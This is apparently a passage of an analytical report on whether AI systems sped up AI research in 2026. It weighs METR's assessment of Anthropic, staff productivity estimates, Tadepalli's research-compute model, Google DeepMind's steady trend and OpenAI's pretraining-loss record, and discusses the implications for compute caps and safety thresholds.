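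Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including them makes it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate, which was still arguable from public models alone. He also notes that adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

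Anthropic's view was close to METR's. In August it said in a public document that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

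All these figures describe well-specified tasks with answers that a program or person can check. Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on many benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure. A doubling on AECI doesn't necessarily mean a doubling in open-ended research ability.

### Why METR credited AI

A faster pace could have many causes. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers three alternative explanations for an earlier jump in Anthropic's results: a fluke, catching up with competitors, and an unusually large amount of training compute. METR had data on training compute and confidently ruled out faster growth in it. Catching up is harder to dismiss, because a company that was catching up would improve faster than the field as a whole, and the figure for all developers is indeed lower.

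METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Its 80% figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more with AI.

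AI was mostly helping people do research, not replacing them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

METR also saw no clear bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Lorica (2026) calls this finding significant in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It would be strong evidence against a compute bottleneck if it meant Anthropic could keep accelerating with the chips it already had. But it could also reflect an expectation that Anthropic would buy many more chips. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, so outsiders can't tell how much it depends on future purchases.

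### How productive would the staff have to be?

AI should raise staff productivity by more than it speeds up progress, because labour is only one input. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, argued that the extra code still implied that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive. Under Greenblatt's formula, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55, staff would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of software progress if research compute stayed on its old path.

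Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrived at a higher number. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The calculation has three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on both software and training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, software progress has to more than double for overall progress to double. It would have to be 3 times as fast if software used to provide half of the progress, and 2.5 times as fast if it provided two thirds. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
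2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and research compute matter equally and σ is 1, software progress grows with the square root of labour. Making it 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra suggests, the necessary gain might be about tenfold.

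Staff at Anthropic gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt examined an earlier fourfold estimate. Taken literally, a fourfold gain means that AI helps as much as letting every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt thought even that was very unlikely at the time.

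The agreement between Cotra's tenfold estimate and the staff's twelvefold one is weaker evidence than it appears, because Cotra's second step assumes that research compute stayed on its previous trend. If compute also rose above that trend, each researcher could test more ideas, and the same progress would take less extra labour. If both inputs rise by the same factor, making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes only 2 to 3 times the labour, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

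### Tadepalli's case for compute

Tadepalli argued in November 2026 that research compute very probably did rise, and that it rose because of AI. When researchers can write the code for ten ideas in the time that one used to take, a company has good reason to give them more chips to test the ideas. The argument uses Greenblatt's formula:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

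Suppose AI makes a fixed staff, H, k times as productive. The company buys research compute, K, until one more unit is worth only what it costs. If v is the value of a unit of progress and r is the price of compute, that happens when

0.45 × v × (kH/K)^0.55 = r

With v and r constant, kH/K must stay constant. K must therefore rise k-fold, which makes progress k^0.55 × k^0.45 = k times as fast.

For a doubling of software progress (k = 2), labour contributes a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, and research compute contributes 2^0.45, or 1.37. On a logarithmic scale, labour provides 55% of the doubling and compute 45%, and these shares are the same for any k. If the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI is split in these proportions, AI labour accounts for 44% of the acceleration, research compute for 36%, and other causes for the remaining 20%.

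METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict this, because a company can greatly expand its experiments while its final training runs grow at the usual rate. The public version of the assessment makes no similar statement about research compute. Some of the interviews support Tadepalli's account. One researcher said that people could now "spam 10 ideas" to see what works, and another said they were "no longer bottlenecked on code", only on ideas and compute.

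### Testing the assumptions

The calculation assumes that every extra unit of compute costs the same, but a company that wants many more chips for experiments may have to pay higher prices or take them from customers and training runs. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post on the website Barlark, gives results without this assumption. Labour's share of the joint effect rises from 55% to 80% only if the marginal cost of compute goes up about 2.5-fold each time the company doubles its compute. Even then, AI labour would account for 64% of the whole acceleration, because other causes account for 20%. If σ is below 1, labour's share of the joint effect stays under 75% even when the marginal cost quadruples with each doubling, because faster researchers then have a greater need for extra compute.

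Anthropic may also have adjusted slowly. For labour to account for 80% of the joint effect, the company would need to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds this implausible because dividing up compute is among the most important decisions an AI company makes. But even a company that pays close attention to compute can't always get chips when it wants them.

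Anthropic's spending provides a rough test of this assumption. Research compute can explain some of the acceleration only if it rose above its old trend, since its steady growth was already contributing to the earlier pace. The figures reported for 2025 and the first half of 2026 imply that the company's spending on R&D compute grew about fourfold a year or slightly more, if everything not spent on customers went to R&D. That is close to the long-run growth that You found in its total compute spending. Research compute would have had to grow about eightfold in a year to end the year at twice its old trend.

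The dollar figures therefore show no clear sign of the jump that Tadepalli's calculation requires. They are too crude to rule it out, because they combine experiments with final training runs, and Anthropic could have moved chips between the two. Still, they are a reason to doubt that research compute rose as much as the formula implies it should.

The exponents matter less than one might expect. If labour had an exponent of 0.9 and compute 0.1, AI labour would account for 72% of the acceleration, but companies' budgets suggest that compute has the larger exponent. If σ is 1, the exponents should match the budget shares, and Anthropic's reported spending in 2025 would put labour's exponent at no more than about 0.41. At 0.41, AI labour would account for only 33% of the acceleration.

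Duplicated effort has the opposite effect. The exponents in Greenblatt's formula add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles progress. If doubling both raised progress by only 74% (a λ of 0.8), a company whose staff became twice as productive should increase research compute 1.6-fold instead of twofold. AI labour would then account for 51% of the acceleration, just above Tadepalli's upper limit of half. Duplication may be less of a problem when existing staff become faster than when a company hires more people, so the original calculation could still be close.

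### Who gets credit for the extra chips?

If Anthropic bought chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could reasonably count the chips' effect as AI's, since they would have been much less useful without AI and the company might never have bought them. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have done so. If so, the 80% and 44% figures don't conflict, because only the first includes the investment that AI prompted.

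An estimate of how fast Anthropic would be progressing if AI assistants had never existed should account for the extra chips, because the company would probably have bought fewer of them without AI. A software intelligence explosion would depend on the smaller effect of AI without extra compute. In Tadepalli's example, AI alone makes software progress 1.46 times as fast, and the full doubling needs both AI and the extra chips.

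The choice also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The doubling must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. The case for this is weaker if chips bought in response to AI count as compute.

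Tadepalli concludes that rules limiting R&D compute look more attractive than METR's attribution suggests. If AI labour caused nearly all of the speed-up, a government that limited compute might have little effect on the pace. If the speed-up needs more experiments, a limit would prevent some of it. Under Greenblatt's formula, if research compute were frozen while AI made staff ten times as productive, software progress would be about 3.5 times as fast instead of ten times. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed caps on both R&D and training compute.

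That would be a large reduction, but progress would still be much faster than before. How well a cap works also depends on σ. With the same weights, the figure would be about 2 if σ is 0.5 and about 5 if σ is 2.58. A cap on all R&D compute would slow progress more than these figures imply, since AI systems that do research also run on chips. Regulators would have to verify how a company uses its chips, and METR has found this difficult even when invited in.

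### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

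AI could write most of the code without speeding up research much. If coding takes a quarter of a researcher's time and AI eliminates that work, the researcher becomes a third more productive. With a labour exponent of 0.55, software progress would then be only 17% faster, which would be hard to see in a capability index. The report is therefore good evidence against a doubling at Google DeepMind, but not against a modest speed-up.

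Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). AI may have become more useful in the weeks between the two statements, or it may have let the company release models more often without changing the trend in its index. The October statement deserves more weight for the period it covers because it refers to a measured trend.

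The two companies used different indices, and their research compute, staff and AI systems may have grown at different rates, so they cannot be treated as an experiment in which Anthropic accelerated and Google DeepMind did not. The contrast mainly shows that widespread use of AI for coding does not guarantee a doubling.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI has published a different kind of measure. *Pretraining* is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model's *log-perplexity*, or loss, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. If the logarithms are natural, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and 0.76 means about 47%.

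In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that AI companies should adopt this measure as a shared standard. Pachocki accepts that competitors could see from the figures where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. Letting a model reason step by step before it answers doesn't lower its loss, so the measure separates progress in pretraining from progress in reasoning. It is therefore narrower than AECI, but less vulnerable to models reaching the top of a benchmark.

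GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a test set from OpenAI's own codebase, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks many rapid advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

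*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. The exact ratio is uncertain because the record contains only 13 models and the second line covers less than a year. The acceleration is still striking, because standard scaling laws predict that loss will fall more and more slowly if training compute grows at a steady rate.

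Loss falling seven times faster doesn't mean that research moved seven times faster, because larger training runs, better data or better algorithms can all lower loss, and a few large advances arriving together could produce a steep line for several months. Better training on code would also affect this test more than a test made of ordinary prose. Even if better algorithms caused the whole change, the curve wouldn't show whether AI labour, human ideas or more experiments produced them. OpenAI was also rapidly increasing its use of coding agents, and the compute for running them, when the curve steepened.

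### Why the 2026 evidence doesn't reveal σ

A company that follows Tadepalli's rule raises research compute in proportion to the productivity of its staff. Its progress would look the same whatever the value of σ, as in Meta's study of AI workers with one GPU each. The table uses the CES production function with a weight of 0.45 on compute and assumes no duplicated effort. Each figure is the pace of software progress relative to the pace without AI.

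| Staff productivity | Research compute | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | Twofold | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Twofold | Unchanged | 1.38 | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.52 |
| Tenfold | Tenfold | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tenfold | Unchanged | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.1 |

The values of σ can be told apart only in the rows where compute is unchanged, and no AI company has reported such a case. Even if one had, the differences after a twofold rise in productivity would be far smaller than METR's uncertainty about the pace of progress at Anthropic.

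Companies probably don't increase compute and cognitive labour in exactly the same proportion, so in principle a researcher could calculate σ from staff productivity, growth in research compute and the resulting progress. In practice, small changes in these numbers lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose software progress at Anthropic is 2.5 times as fast as before, and ignore the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If staff are 12 times as productive, as they said in the Slack polls, and research compute stayed on its old trend, σ is about 0.6. If they are only four times as productive, as an earlier staff survey suggested, σ is about 3. But if staff are four times as productive and research compute was also 50% above its old trend, σ is about 0.8.
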